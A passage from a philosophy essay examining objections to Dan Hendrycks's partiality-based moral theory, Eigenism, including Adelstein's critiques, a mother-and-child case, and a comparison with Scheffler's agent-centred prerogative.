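In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues that similarity to oneself has no moral importance. He objects that Hendrycks's theory would give him slightly more reason to care about someone who shared his favourite colour, and might require a parent to save a stranger's child from a fire before her own if the stranger's child resembled her more.

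Hendrycks can reply that connectedness includes shared history, which a stranger's child usually lacks. But a couple who adopted a baby this morning have hardly any history with her, and most people would think they should already put her first. Adelstein adds that parents should help their children for the children's sake, not because the children are part of the parents. This seems right. Hendrycks describes care for others as self-interest in people who realise how far their selves extend, so he gives parents the wrong reason to help their children, even when he is right that they should.

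Adelstein also objects to splitting credit among copies. If Bob is being tortured, this theory implies that creating a million copies of him being tortured would hardly matter, because the copies would divide up the concern already given to Bob. The *Hamlet* comparison makes sense for survival, since a being with an up-to-date backup may lose little when someone deletes it, but not for pain, because each copy of Bob feels his own pain.

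Adelstein's best-known objection is to the size of the weights. He calculates that, by Hendrycks's estimates, a person matters about 360 billion times as much to himself as a foreign stranger does, so enjoying one meal would be more important than feeding everyone in India. The estimates in the table above give a ratio of about 920 billion.

Hendrycks warns that his inputs are informed guesses, but any estimate made this way will give each stranger a minute weight, because strangers share the credit for common information with billions of others. He points out that strangers matter more as a group, which can make it rational to support a policy that helps millions of them and requires little personal sacrifice. Yet by his figures the world's strangers have a combined connectedness of only about 0.007, so one more year of life for the woman would outweigh forty more years for every stranger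 on Earth.

A defender could say that the weights describe what each person has reason to care about, not how much anyone matters absolutely. This makes the view less conceited, since the stranger gives himself the same priority, but no more acceptable. Hendrycks thinks rationality and morality coincide, so on his view she would still be right to choose the year. He adds that people have self-interested reasons to uphold rules against harming others, but such rules may not apply when she merely declines to help.

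### Eigenism as common sense

An essay in AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism for the people who build AI. It argues that many of them lean towards utilitarianism, which would favour replacing humans if digital minds could be happier. Even those who don't want humans to die out might take the risk. For instance, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, some employees might release AIs that they expected to govern better.

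The claim about utilitarianism is largely correct, and Shulman and Bostrom say much the same about its simplest form. The claim about employees has weaker support. Much of the evidence is about marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. None of this shows what anyone would do if human survival were at stake, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

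The essay also says that Eigenism tracks commonsense morality, but this is doubtful even within a family. Suppose a mother with forty good years left can die to save her only child, who would have eighty. By Hendrycks's estimates, her years count as about 23 and the child's as about 7. Under Eigenism, she should therefore let the child die unless grief would ruin most of her remaining life, and few people would call that common sense.

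### When favouring oneself is required

The mother would be making a mistake if she saved her child, whereas Scheffler would let her choose. Hendrycks thinks his theory, Eigenism, which treats partiality as the ideal, improves on Scheffler's prerogative. He calls the prerogative a moral "hall pass" because it lets people depart from an ideal of impartiality. He notes that Eigenism can approximate the prerogative's weights by giving the agent a large weight and everyone else a weight of 1.

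If the multiplier is 10, and the woman would lose 50 units without her medicine while the being would lose 400, Scheffler lets her choose whether to keep it. An eigenist with the same weights has to say that giving it away is wrong, because her loss counts as 500. On the eigenist's view, she must hand it over if the being would lose 600, and she has a choice only when the two weighted losses are exactly equal.

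Adelstein makes the same point about strangers. Most people think it is good to help strangers beyond what duty requires, but on Hendrycks's view it is "actively wrong" once the strangers' weighted gain is smaller than the helper's loss. Adelstein adds that if each act of help involves the same loss and does the same amount of good, then on this view a person must either always help or never help. Scheffler's formula also gives the same verdict on every such act, but when it doesn't require a person to help, she may still help as often as she likes.

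By Hendrycks's estimates, a chambermaid is wrong to stay in the fire for a Fénelon she has never met, unless he has hundreds of billions of times as much to lose as she does. Only the prerogative lets her choose between dying for him, as Godwin said she had to, and leaving him there, as Hendrycks implies she must.
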